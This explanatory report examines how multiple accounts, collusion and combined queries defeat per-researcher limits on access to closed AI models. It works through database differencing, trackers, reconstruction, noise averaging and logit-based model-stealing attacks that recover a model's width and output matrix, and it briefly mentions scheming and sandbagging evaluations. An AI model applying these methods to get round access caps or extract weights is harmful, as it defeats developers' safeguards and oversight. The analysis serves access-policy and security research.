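# How multiple accounts, collusion and combined queries defeat per-researcher limits on access to AI models

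## Per-researcher limits and what they assume

A per-researcher limit caps what one account, or one named researcher, may obtain from a closed AI model. A model is closed when its developer keeps its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, on the developer's own servers. Outsiders send text and get text back, as with the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Safety researchers often want to see more than the text, and some developers have started to show a few of them more, on conditions. A cap per person is easy to write down and administer, but it doesn't address what happens when one person holds ten accounts or ten people share their results.

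### What researchers want to see

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to compute new lists from the old ones. These lists are the model's activations. The model computes its logits from the last activations, with one score for each token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A gradient measures how much some quantity, such as the model's error on a sentence, would change if a particular weight or activation changed slightly. "Internals" means the weights and all the quantities the model computes from them during use.

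Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from these quantities, while other testers use only its replies. With activations, they can train a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise, say, when the model represents a statement as false. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that probes may help catch sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. With gradients, researchers can trace which inner quantities an answer depended on and search much faster for inputs that bring out hidden behaviour.

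Logits mostly save testers work. Suppose a model has a 0.3 per cent chance of opening its reply with "Sure" when it ought to refuse. A tester who sees only replies would need more than 300 tries, on average, to see this happen once, but could calculate the probability from a single query if given the logits. Evaluators also need logits for routine measures such as perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts a text. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) calls for access to logits for this reason.

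One reason for developers to withhold this material is that it could help someone copy the model. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who receives log-probabilities (the logarithms of the next-token probabilities) may be able to work out architectural details such as the width of the model's layers, and that activations and gradients could make it possible to recover parts of the weights. Anyone who has the full weights can run the model without the developer's involvement or safeguards.

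Access also creates a risk of misuse. Evaluators sometimes work with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and a malicious evaluator could ask it for help with a cyberattack. An honest evaluator could still lose control of notes on how to get past the safety filters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same two reasons, usefulness to malicious actors and commercial sensitivity, for showing evaluators material that the company will not publish. It is less clear how much each form of access adds to either danger, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both among its unanswered research questions.

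### Three kinds of cap

Structured access is the usual proposal for managing these fears. The developer keeps the weights and lets outsiders run permitted operations on the model through an interface. A researcher might submit a sentence and receive the activations from one layer, but could not download the layer itself. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels by depth. Black-box access covers queries and replies. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning (further training) on the researcher's own data and a limited view of internals, such as logits or some activations. White-box access, in their scheme, includes full activations, gradients and logits, and lets the researcher both view and alter the model's internal states. They argue that even white-box access need not involve moving the weights off the developer's servers.

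Access rules need to limit how many operations a researcher may run, as well as which ones. The mildest such limit is a rate limit, which caps the number of queries in a given period and resets when the period ends. A researcher might be allowed 100 activation queries a day, for instance. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest combining a rate limit with a fixed end date when auditors inspect sensitive material such as hidden reasoning traces, because controlling the volume lowers the risk of large-scale extraction.

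A total query budget does not renew. A researcher given 5,000 queries for a project may use them all in a weekend or spread them over a year.

Counting queries is crude, though, since one query may return a yes or no and another a list of thousands of numbers. A leakage budget instead counts information, measured in bits in the simplest version. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a number at 16-bit precision at most 16, so a budget of 1,600 bits allows 1,600 yes-or-no answers or 100 such numbers. It would not cover one full list of activations from a layer 4,096 numbers wide, which could carry up to 65,536 bits. Most of those bits may be useless to a thief, and the formulas for accumulated leakage are meant to give a closer estimate of the real loss.

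### When the caps stop protecting the model

Each of these caps limits a single account, but every account queries the same model. A cap therefore protects the model only if each account belongs to a different party, the parties don't share the answers they get, and an amount of access that is safe in one period is still safe after many. Each condition can fail even if the other two hold.

Sybil accounts look independent, but one party controls them all, so a limit on each account does not limit the party's total queries. Someone with 20 accounts, each with the 5,000-query budget, can make 100,000 queries without any account exceeding its limit. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that a system with no trusted authority to vouch for identities cannot, in general, keep such accounts out.

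Collusion means that real, distinct account holders pool the answers they receive. Together, 20 researchers with 5,000 queries each can make 100,000 queries, as many as one person with 20 such accounts, and the server logs can look identical in both cases. Although the word suggests wrongdoing, the practice is often innocent. Colleagues in a laboratory routinely share data, and a researcher who publishes her recorded activations so that others can check her work has pooled them with every reader.

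Identity checks do little about this because everyone involved is who they claim to be, so contracts are more useful. The sample terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside assessors to keep information confidential, including the outputs of unreleased models, and to submit publications for approval. In one of the excerpts, the confidentiality duty ends after two years for anything that is not a trade secret.

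Composition is the way information from separate answers adds up when someone combines them. The simplest case is one researcher collecting many answers over time. A limit of 100 queries a day allows 36,500 answers a year, a total the company may never have decided was safe. A total query budget solves this for one project, but the answers can keep accumulating if the company grants a fresh budget for the next project on the same model.

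Answers can also reveal more in combination than a count of queries would suggest. Suppose a developer releases activations only as averages over 100 or more inputs. A researcher asks for the average value of one activation over 100 sentences and gets 0.50. She adds one sentence, asks for the average over all 101, and gets 0.51. The two totals are 100 × 0.50 = 50 and 101 × 0.51 = 51.51, so the activation for the added sentence is 1.51, a single-input value that the rule was meant to withhold. This takes two queries, so two colluding researchers could do it with one query each.

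### Outside access in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, most outside evaluators had too little access to model internals for a cap on that access to matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most worked with the same public access as ordinary users, a select few had early or privileged access, and grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to closed models. Time was also limited. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

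According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI gave Apollo time-bounded, rate-limited access to the raw chains of thought of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The models write out this long reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI does not show the raw text to ordinary users. Apollo received access so that it could look for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer does not share. Gomez and colleagues cite a study that OpenAI and Apollo published in September 2025, but give no figure for the rate or the period. Apollo had also evaluated both models before their release. In the system card that April, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the risk of smaller real-world harms "may be further assessed through assessing internal reasoning traces", so the later access seems to have met a need that the pre-release evaluation exposed.

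The case is a weaker precedent for access to model internals than it looks. Reasoning traces are text, even when they are private, and Charnock and colleagues class access to raw chains of thought as black-box access. The limit also applied to a single known organisation, so OpenAI did not have to determine whether several accounts had the same owner.

Other evaluators got comparable material. In November 2025, OpenAI's default was to offer models that were ready or intended for release, and to give deeper access only where an evaluation required it. For GPT-5, several organisations read chains of thought directly, and testers in cybersecurity and biosafety had versions with and without safeguards. OpenAI also provided zero data retention where assessors needed it, which protects their test questions and presumably leaves the company with fewer records for detecting pooling. Separately, OpenAI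 gave the UK institute helpful-only models, prototypes of its safeguards and the chains of thought of its internal safety monitors. The non-profit evaluator METR received more than that for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which several developers each supplied their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

External evaluators gained deeper access again in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI let them work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises earlier external testing, which until recently had often covered only the final version of a model shortly before release. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo,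 METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the research laboratory Transluce, in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing the company's own alignment evaluations.

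Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the choice of partners but agreed that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

These programmes seem to control access more through selection, contracts and a supervised room than through per-researcher limits. That can work for four organisations, but it is not clear that it would work for hundreds of academic interpretability researchers working remotely, which is where per-researcher caps on access to model internals would matter.

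### Where direct evidence is missing

These accounts of outside access report no Sybil or collusion attack on a programme that exposes internals, but that is weak evidence that such programmes are secure against them. Very few have existed. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluations typically run under confidential contracts, so an incident might never become public. Pooling that stays within every individual cap may also go undetected.

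Evidence about pooling therefore has to come from related settings. Most of it comes from chat interfaces and commercial APIs (the interfaces through which other software queries a model), including the account networks of 2026. Research databases provide more, because statisticians have studied for decades how permitted answers about groups can be combined to expose individuals. Model extraction experiments show how well a model can be reconstructed from a given set of its answers, though they seldom involve more than one account.

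The chat cases are an imperfect guide to attacks on model internals. A chat reply is a few hundred words, while a query for one layer's activations on a page of text can return more than a million numbers, so an attacker seeking internals might need far fewer accounts. But chat accounts are cheap and often nearly anonymous, whereas a place in an evaluator programme requires a signed contract and a known employer. With no documented case involving internals, it is hard to say which difference matters more.

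## How answers add up across accounts and over time

A statistical database gives out totals and averages for groups of people but withholds individual records. Computer scientists have studied these systems since the 1970s, and much of what they learned about combined answers applies, with some care, to queries about a model. The simplest safeguard is a minimum group size, which stops anyone from asking for the "average" salary of one person. But someone can still ask for the total salaries of two large groups that differ by one person, then subtract to find that person's salary.

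### One total minus another

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how this works using an invented database of 12 university employees. The system answers a question only if it covers between two and ten people. Without the upper limit, someone could subtract the total for 11 people from the total for all 12 to find the remaining person's salary. Dodd is the only woman among the computer science professors, so the system refuses to give a total for female computer science professors. But it will give the total salary for all five women, $90,000, and for the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference of $15,000 is Dodd's salary.

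The rule allows both questions, so a system that judges each question alone will answer both. To catch the pair, it has to compare new questions with old ones. Denning and Schlorer describe several ways to do this in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983). One is to refuse any question whose group overlaps too much with an earlier group, but they dismiss this as useless in practice because most studies need overlapping groups (all employees, then the men, then the women). A more precise control, the "audit expert", records every sum the system has given out and checks whether the next one would let the questioner solve for a single person's value. It would refuse the second question about the women's salaries, but it would not catch someone who works out a close estimate instead of the exact figure.

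Suppose the five women's total is requested through account A and the total for the four through account B. If the system keeps a separate history for each account, each history contains one harmless question, and even a perfect audit of either would find nothing wrong. Anyone with both answers can subtract one from the other, as with the averaged activations in the earlier example of 100 and 101 sentences.

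Dodd's case requires the questioner to know something about Dodd. Jan Schlörer had already shown how to turn such knowledge into a "tracker", a permitted group that helps the questioner work out a forbidden figure. Denning and colleagues then found that one well-chosen group can serve as a tracker for the whole database. Their example uses the seven men. The questioner asks for the total salary of everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor, which is $119,000, and then of everyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor, which is $90,000. Added together, the two answers include Dodd's salary twice and everyone else's once. The questioner then adds the men's total to the women's to get the total for all 12 employees, $194,000, and subtracts it to find Dodd's salary, which is $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

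This "general tracker" needs at most six queries to find any forbidden total, so six accounts could ask one question each. Denning and colleagues concluded that "compromise is straightforward and cheap," and raising the minimum group size doesn't help much. The method works for minimums of up to a quarter of the database, and a version with two groups works for minimums of up to a third. When the minimum is a third, the system answers only questions about groups that contain between one third and two thirds of the records.

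### Too many answers that are too accurate

An operator can also blur the answers by adding random errors. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied how large the errors have to be. In their model, each of *n* people has a secret 0 or 1, and a query picks any group of people and returns roughly how many of them have a 1. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of *n*, someone who asks enough questions can reconstruct nearly all the secret values. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so a system whose counts are off by about five would be vulnerable, even though an error of five in a count of 2,500 looks like reasonable protection.

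The attacker asks for counts over many random groups, then looks for any list of 10,000 zeros and ones that fits all the answers to within the known error. Suppose a list is wrong about 1,000 people. A random group contains about half of them, and the wrong zeros and wrong ones partly cancel, but the list's count for the group will still typically be off by about 16 or more. If the system's errors never exceed five, a few dozen random groups are very likely to rule this list out. There are so many wrong lists that the attacker needs thousands of answers to eliminate all the badly wrong ones. Any list that still fits must then be close to the truth, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can quickly find a good one.

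The number of answers matters for per-researcher limits because attacks of this kind reveal almost nothing until the attacker has about as many answers as there are records, and then reveal most of the records at once. If an attack needs about 10,000 answers and each account is capped at 500 queries, no single account gets close, but twenty accounts together would have about enough. An operator who checked those accounts one by one could truthfully report that none of them had obtained anything important. Attempts to recover a language model's parameters have a similar structure, with unknown weights in place of unknown bits.

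### Adding up ε

Differential privacy is the standard way to put a number on this kind of leakage. It limits how much any answer may depend on one person's record. Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's record is missing from D′. A noisy procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S].

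ε (epsilon) is the amount of leakage allowed, so a smaller value means better protection. At ε = 0.1, including the person's record can make any output at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. A looser version of the definition adds a tiny probability δ to the right-hand side, which roughly allows for rare cases when the guarantee fails.

Survey researchers have long used a procedure that meets the definition. Each respondent answers a yes-or-no question but reverses the answer with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). With ε = 4, respondents give the false answer less than 2 per cent of the time, which gives them little protection. With ε = 1 they give it 27 per cent of the time, and with ε = 0.1 about 47.5 per cent, so a single reply is hardly more informative than a coin toss.

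When someone combines answers, the bounds multiply. If one answer can make the evidence for a fact up to e^ε times stronger, two answers with independent noise can make it up to e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε) times stronger. By this rule, called basic composition, *k* accounts with a budget of ε each can together leak up to *k*ε. One account with ε = 0.1 has a strong guarantee, but 100 of them together have almost none, because their total is 10 and the evidence can become e^10, or about 22,000, times stronger.

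Basic composition assumes the worst, namely that every answer leaks as much as it can and in the same direction. Noise doesn't behave like that. Some answers point towards the truth and others away from it, so the total leakage resembles a walk with many steps forward and back and a slight drift forward. Advanced composition takes this into account. Except for a small probability δ′, the total leakage of *k* answers is at most

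ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term allows for the steps back and forth and grows only with the square root of *k*, while the second is the drift, which grows in proportion to *k*. For ε = 0.1, *k* = 100 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is 0.1 × √(200 × 13.8) ≈ 5.26 and the second is 10 × 0.105 ≈ 1.05, so the total is about 6.3.

| Accounts that pool answers, each with ε = 0.1 | Basic bound | Advanced bound (δ′ = 10⁻⁶) |
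|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27.1 |

The basic bound is tighter for ten accounts, and the advanced formula becomes tighter at about 35. Both are valid, so an operator can always use the smaller. Even the tighter bound doesn't make a per-account budget adequate, since a total of 6.3 still allows the evidence to become about 550 times stronger. The advanced formula also helps only when each answer leaks very little. Once ε exceeds about 0.69, its drift term alone is larger than *k*ε, so it can never improve on the basic bound.

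Companies have used such budgets. In *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API*, Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020) describe a service that tells marketers which articles LinkedIn members read. They explain that a minimum group size would not have been enough, because a marketer could ask about chief executives in India, then about chief executives in India or at LinkedIn, and compare the results. The service therefore adds noise and gives each analyst a budget. For the kind of noise the service adds, Rogers and colleagues use a tighter composition formula, which would give about 2.8 in the example with 100 answers. According to *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, maintained by the privacy blogger Ted, each query uses ε = 0.15 and each analyst may use up to 34.9 a month.

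That monthly figure is already high, and it applies to only one analyst. Rogers and colleagues state that they assume analysts do not collude. If ten analysts pooled their answers, the basic bound would be 349 a month. Assuming no collusion may be a reasonable risk for a marketing tool, where the customers are often competitors with little reason to share answers, but it is less reasonable for academic research.

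The formulas for differential privacy also have to be adapted before they apply to model internals. Differential privacy adds noise to hide any one person's record while keeping the overall statistics useful. A company that exposes activations wants to protect its weights as a whole, and every activation depends on many of them. The company would first have to decide which differences between two possible models the answers should hide, and there is no obvious equivalent of one person's record. Setting the budget in bits avoids that decision, but the bits revealed add up across accounts in the same way.

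### Averaging the noise away

The damage from pooling is clearest when every account submits the same query. Suppose a company adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each activation it releases, and the true value is 1.51. One researcher may well get 1.0 or 2.0. If 100 accounts submit the query and someone averages the answers, the errors mostly cancel.

If *k* answers have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the variances add, so the sum has variance *k*σ². Averaging divides the sum by *k* and its variance by *k*², which leaves a variance of σ²/*k* and a standard deviation of σ/√*k*. With σ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is 0.05 for 100 accounts and 0.005 for 10,000. To leave the group of 100 as uncertain as a single researcher was meant to be, the company would have to make the noise ten times larger for everyone, including researchers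 who share nothing.

A single account can do the same by repeating its question, but only until it reaches its query cap. Extra accounts remove that limit. They also spread the repeated questions across separate histories, whereas even a crude check would detect them in a single history.

### The same noise for the same question

A better defense against averaging is to compute the noise from the question itself and a secret key. Anyone who repeats the question then gets the same wrong answer, so averaging doesn't help. All accounts must share the key, because 100 accounts with separate keys would receive 100 different errors and could still average them. According to Ted's list, LinkedIn's service uses consistent noise of this kind, so the same query on the same day always returns the same answer.

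It is hard to decide what counts as the same question. Denning and Schlorer wrote in 1983 that logically equivalent queries should get identical answers, but that there is no efficient way to reduce arbitrary queries to a standard form. They suggested restricting the query language so that users could join conditions only with "and".

Aircloak publicly tested consistent noise in Diffix, a commercial product that sits between analysts and a database and originally allowed unlimited queries. For each condition in a query, such as "age = 37", Diffix adds two noise terms. The static term depends only on the text of the condition and a secret value. The dynamic term also depends on exactly which people the query matches. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), a paper on the product's design, explains that the static noise defends against averaging and the dynamic noise against differencing. A query with three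 conditions gets six terms, each with a variance of 1, so the noise in its answer has a standard deviation of about 2.4.

*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed that the noise itself revealed private information about people. Suppose an attacker knows enough about Bob to single him out and wants to learn whether he has a certain illness. She asks for two counts of people without the illness who share some of Bob's known attributes, wording one query to exclude him. If Bob is ill, he is in neither count, so both queries match exactly the same people and nearly all the noise cancels when she subtracts one answer from the other.

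She can't tell much from one pair of queries, so she repeats it with a redundant condition added, such as age below 150. The queries still match the same people, but the new wording changes part of the noise. If Bob is ill, the new noise cancels too, and the difference stays the same across wordings. If he is healthy, the two queries match different groups, so their noise doesn't cancel and the difference varies. Diffix rounds its answers, which makes the pattern less clear but still visible.

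On four datasets, Gadotti and colleagues inferred private attributes with 93.3 to 97.1 per cent accuracy, using a median of 304 queries per person. A version limited to 32 queries per person covered 55.4 per cent of the people in a dataset and was right 91.7 per cent of the time. They tested their own implementation of the published design, not a customer's live system, and their attacker had one account and no cap to evade. Still, a modest cap would hardly matter against the 32-query version, because an attacker limited to eight queries per account would need only four accounts.

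Aircloak had offered prizes for attacks of this sort. Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim, for example, carried out a version of the 2003 reconstruction attack against an early release. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* criticises the product's design but praises the company's openness, and notes that Aircloak has since addressed the vulnerabilities found through the programme. In the later and simpler *Diffix Elm* (2022), analysts can't freely choose which people a count includes, which makes reconstruction harder. Its designers say reconstruction could still work if a table contains long, randomly assigned identifiers that the attacker already knows.

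Language models make rewording easier, since a prompt can be phrased in endless ways. But rewording is also less useful, because a new phrasing usually changes the true activations, so averaging over paraphrases combines different values. However, in most current language models, the activations at a given word depend only on that word and the text before it, so changing the prompt's ending leaves them unchanged. If a company computed its noise from the whole prompt, each new ending would give fresh noise for the same value. The company could fix this by computing the noise for each word from the text up to and including that word.

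Consistent noise prevents people from getting a more accurate answer by repeating a question, but no choice of key stops them from combining the answers to different questions. Differencing and reconstruction both work this way.

### Budgets that renew

Every calculation for *k* accounts also applies to one account over *k* periods, so a leakage budget that renews does not limit total leakage over time, just as a daily query limit does not limit total queries. At ε = 1 a month, one account can reach ε = 36 in three years by the basic rule, and 20 accounts together can reach 720.

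The best-known historical case is Apple's, although there the users need protection and the company collects the answers. Since 2016 Apple has gathered statistics on, for example, popular emoji by having each device add noise to its reports before sending them. Apple published little about the settings at first, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked them out by studying the software's code and configuration files, changing the settings, and watching what the system did (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

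Each item sent to Apple carried an ε of 1 or 2, which is in line with academic practice. But a device could send several items a day, and the four features that Apple first announced could together use a total ε of up to 16 a day. The budget renewed daily, and any unused part carried over. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days would accumulate 20 reports, and if she then typed two emoji in each of ten languages, the system could send them all within two days. There was no cap on the total over the life of the device. At 16 a day, the bound on privacy loss reaches 5,840 after a year, which is too large to guarantee any privacy.

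Tang and colleagues noted that one of the four features didn't seem to work on Macs yet, so the real daily maximum was 6 there and 14 on iPhones. They also noted that Apple sent no user or device identifiers with the reports, which should make it hard to collect one person's reports and combine them. The daily budget would matter most if someone managed to do so. Suppose a device reported the same yes-or-no habit every day with ε = 1, and so gave the false answer 27 per cent of the time. Anyone who gathered 31 of its reports and took the majority answer would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

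Apple has since disclosed more about its settings but has kept the renewing budget. Its *Differential Privacy Overview*, in a version from the time of iOS 11, lists an ε and a daily limit on reports for each feature. In it, Apple says that it stores no identifiers or IP addresses and deletes the data after at most 18 months, but concedes that many observations of a single user could in theory reveal that user's activity. The digital rights group Access Now welcomed Apple's refusal to link reports but pointed out that the privacy loss, measured by ε, was still unbounded over time. Ted's list now gives a daily maximum ε of 2 to 16, depending on the feature. The total for someone who uses every feature is 54, which is higher than Tang and colleagues found but covers more features. In 2025 Apple extended the technique to Genmoji, its AI emoji generator, and announced it for other AI features.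 It again stressed that reports carry no identifier, but gave no ε or lifetime total.

Other organisations also state their privacy budgets (ε) per period. Google's pandemic mobility reports allowed an ε of 2.64 per user per day, and Microsoft's Windows telemetry allows 1.672 per user every six hours, or about 6.7 a day. Outsiders often can't check such figures. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε varies more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies don't disclose enough about their settings.

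Two of the usual justifications for renewing budgets don't apply to researchers who query a model. Apple can plausibly say that it never links reports from the same device, but a researcher already has all her own answers and can combine them. At LinkedIn, new activity arrives every day and old records drop out after 30 days, so Rogers and colleagues assume that they can safely refresh the budgets. A model's weights, however, stay fixed for as long as the company serves that version, so activations collected in June add to what January's revealed about the same weights.

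A company could still grant access period by period if the allowance shrank each time. If ε were 1 in the first month and halved each month after that, the total would never exceed 2. But by the seventh month the researcher would have an allowance of less than 0.02, which few projects could use. The alternative is a lifetime total for each version of the model, which the company would have to set before it knows what researchers will want to ask.

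### Harmless answers and harmful knowledge

Answers in ordinary text can add up, as numerical ones can. A company may refuse to answer a dangerous question but answer several innocent ones whose replies, read together, bring the reader closer to the same knowledge. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) give a formal account of this and argue that a provider can't establish safety by checking replies one at a time, because the harm may come from what a reader can infer from the whole set.

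Their measure takes a question that the provider wants to keep unanswered and compares an adversary's confidence in the correct answer before and after seeing all the replies. If the confidence rises from *p* to *p*′, the leakage is *p*′ × ln(*p*′/*p*). A rise from 10 to 90 per cent scores about 2, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent scores only about 0.02, although both are ninefold. The second score is reasonably low because an adversary with 0.9 per cent confidence in the correct answer has still not gained much. A reply that only makes the adversary surer of something permitted adds nothing to the score.

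Glukhov and colleagues then prove a composition rule. If the provider ensures that no single reply leaks more than ε, then *k* replies leak at most *k*ε plus a term for the dependence between them. That extra term can be zero, for instance when the model's replies are deterministic, but it can also account for all of the leakage. Suppose a safe's code is the sum of two random numbers of unlimited size, and each reply reveals one of them. Someone who sees only one number learns nothing about the code, so the leakage per reply and *k*ε are both zero, yet someone who sees both can work out the code exactly. This is the most important difference from basic composition in differential privacy, where *k*ε is always a valid bound. It means that adding up the leakage of individually harmless replies can badly understate the leakage of the set.

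*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's harmless outputs carry some information about a secret in its prompt, even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it.

Glukhov and colleagues assume that the adversary can hold separate conversations, so the defence can't rely on seeing the earlier ones. Several accounts create the same situation. If a provider bases its per-reply limit on one account's quota but 20 accounts share their replies, the provider has picked too small a *k*. The bound on what the group learns is then 20 times larger, before accounting for any dependence between replies.

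The provider must also specify the forbidden questions in advance and make assumptions about what adversaries already believe, which usually requires more knowledge than it has. The assumptions matter because a novice may learn a great deal from a reply that adds nothing to what an expert knows. All this is hard for text and would be harder for activations, which are lists of numbers, because nobody can yet identify everything a skilled analyst might learn from them.

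Even with perfect knowledge, a provider can't protect against leakage without making the model less useful to honest users. The simplest defence in the paper returns an empty reply at random, often enough to keep the expected leakage under the limit. Suppose the worst possible reply leaks 2 units, the provider wants ten replies to leak no more than 1 unit in total, and the replies are independent. Each reply may then leak 0.1 units on average, so the model can give a real answer only 5 per cent of the time. If the provider has to allow for 20 colluding accounts with ten replies each, that falls to 0.25 per cent. Wherever the provider applies this defence, the model's usefulness to honest users falls in the same proportion. Glukhov and colleagues prove that cleverer defences are limited too. When an honest user's interests lie close to a forbidden topic, a reply can't be very informative to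 that user without also helping someone who wants the forbidden answer.

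## What combined answers reveal about a language model

People may collect a model's answers to learn different things about it. Some want an architectural fact, such as the width of its layers, and others want the exact values of some of its weights. A competitor may want only the model's abilities, and can copy many of them by training another model on the answers, without learning any of the original's weights. These goals require very different amounts of data, so a per-researcher limit that prevents one may not prevent another.

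Combined answers can reveal all the weights of a simple model. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied models such as logistic regression, which multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability. An attacker has to find *d* + 1 unknowns, the *d* weights and the constant. Converting a probability back into the total gives one equation, so *d* + 1 answers to random inputs are almost always enough to solve for them all. With 650 queries, the researchers copied a digit-recognition model that they had trained on Amazon's prediction service, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

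Because none of these questions depends on an earlier answer, the equations work equally well whether one person asked all 650 or 20 people asked about 33 each.

### Why the rank stops growing

A language model's last step has a similar form. By then the model has reduced the text to a list of *d* numbers, its final activations *h*, where *d* is the model's hidden width. It multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has *d* columns and a row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, *W*·*h*, is the list of logits. The vocabulary is usually much larger than *d*. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 computes each list of 100,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers.

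A toy model with five tokens and a width of 2 might answer two prompts with the logits (2, 1, 0, 4, 3) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 2). Because the width is 2, every other answer must be a weighted sum of these two. Twice the first minus the second, for example, is (3, 1, −1, 8, 4). Someone who has the first two answers and any two numbers from this third one can calculate its other three.

The rank of a collection of answers is the number of them that are not mixes of the others. It grows by one with each new answer until it reaches *d*, and then it stops. Because of rounding, each further answer still adds a trace of something new, but the drop in how much it adds is easy to see. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) identified the width of Pythia-1.4B, an open model 2,048 numbers wide, from slightly more than 2,048 answers.

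Suppose a company allows each researcher 500 full logit vectors from a model with a width *d* of 4,096. One account's vectors have a rank of 500, which shows only that the width is at least 500. If eight accounts pool their answers to different prompts, they have 4,000 vectors, and the rank is 4,000 and still growing. A ninth account brings the total to 4,500 vectors, but the rank stops at 4,096, which is the width. A cautious group might collect 1,000 more vectors than the width, which would take eleven accounts. As with the reconstruction attacks on databases, no single account's answers reveal much.

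From the same 4,500 vectors, the group can also recover *W* multiplied by an unknown invertible *d*-by-*d* matrix *G*. It cannot determine *G* because it sees only the product *W*·*h*, and the pair *W*·*G* and *G*⁻¹·*h* produces exactly the same logits for any such *G*. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for a standard transformer (the usual design for language models), nobody can recover *W* exactly from logits alone.

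*W* is also a small part of the model. LLaMA 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its *W* holds about 131 million of the model's roughly 7 billion weights, or less than 2 per cent.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a model's output probabilities determine its final activations, again up to an unknown linear change of coordinates. A company that withholds activations but releases full logits has therefore still released the final layer's activations, in unknown coordinates.

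### The 2024 attacks on commercial models

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full logits, the model's scores for every possible next token. Some returned the log-probabilities of the five or so most likely tokens and let users add a "logit bias" to raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Raising a token's score could move it into the top few, so a user could reconstruct the full set of logits by combining many queries with different biases. Two groups discovered this at about the same time.

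Carlini and colleagues first checked their method on six open models, and in five cases the width they recovered was right to within one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. They then tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The queries to find the widths of ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048) cost $1 and $2. Recovering *W* for these models, up to the unknown change of coordinates, cost $4 and $12. They also found the exact widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering *W* for those two would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish those for gpt-3.5-turbo.

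Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from the model in February 2024, for less than $1,000, and found that the rank of the combined outputs levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers often choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the rank up. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, although a model that uses only some of its weights for each token could have many more.

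Finlayson and colleagues also show that one party's answers can reduce the number of API calls everyone else needs. They calculated that rebuilding one full output from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo takes 20,000 to 25,000 calls. Someone who already has *d* independent outputs needs only about 800 calls for each further one and can calculate the rest, as in the toy example. They point out that one person can collect those first outputs and share them with any number of others. Once somebody has published that collection, a researcher can rebuild about 25 times as many outputs under the same cap as when starting from nothing.

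A research programme that returns full logits gives a researcher in one answer what a commercial user needed 20,000 or more calls to get. A company that based a researcher's cap on ordinary API traffic could easily set it thousands of times too high.

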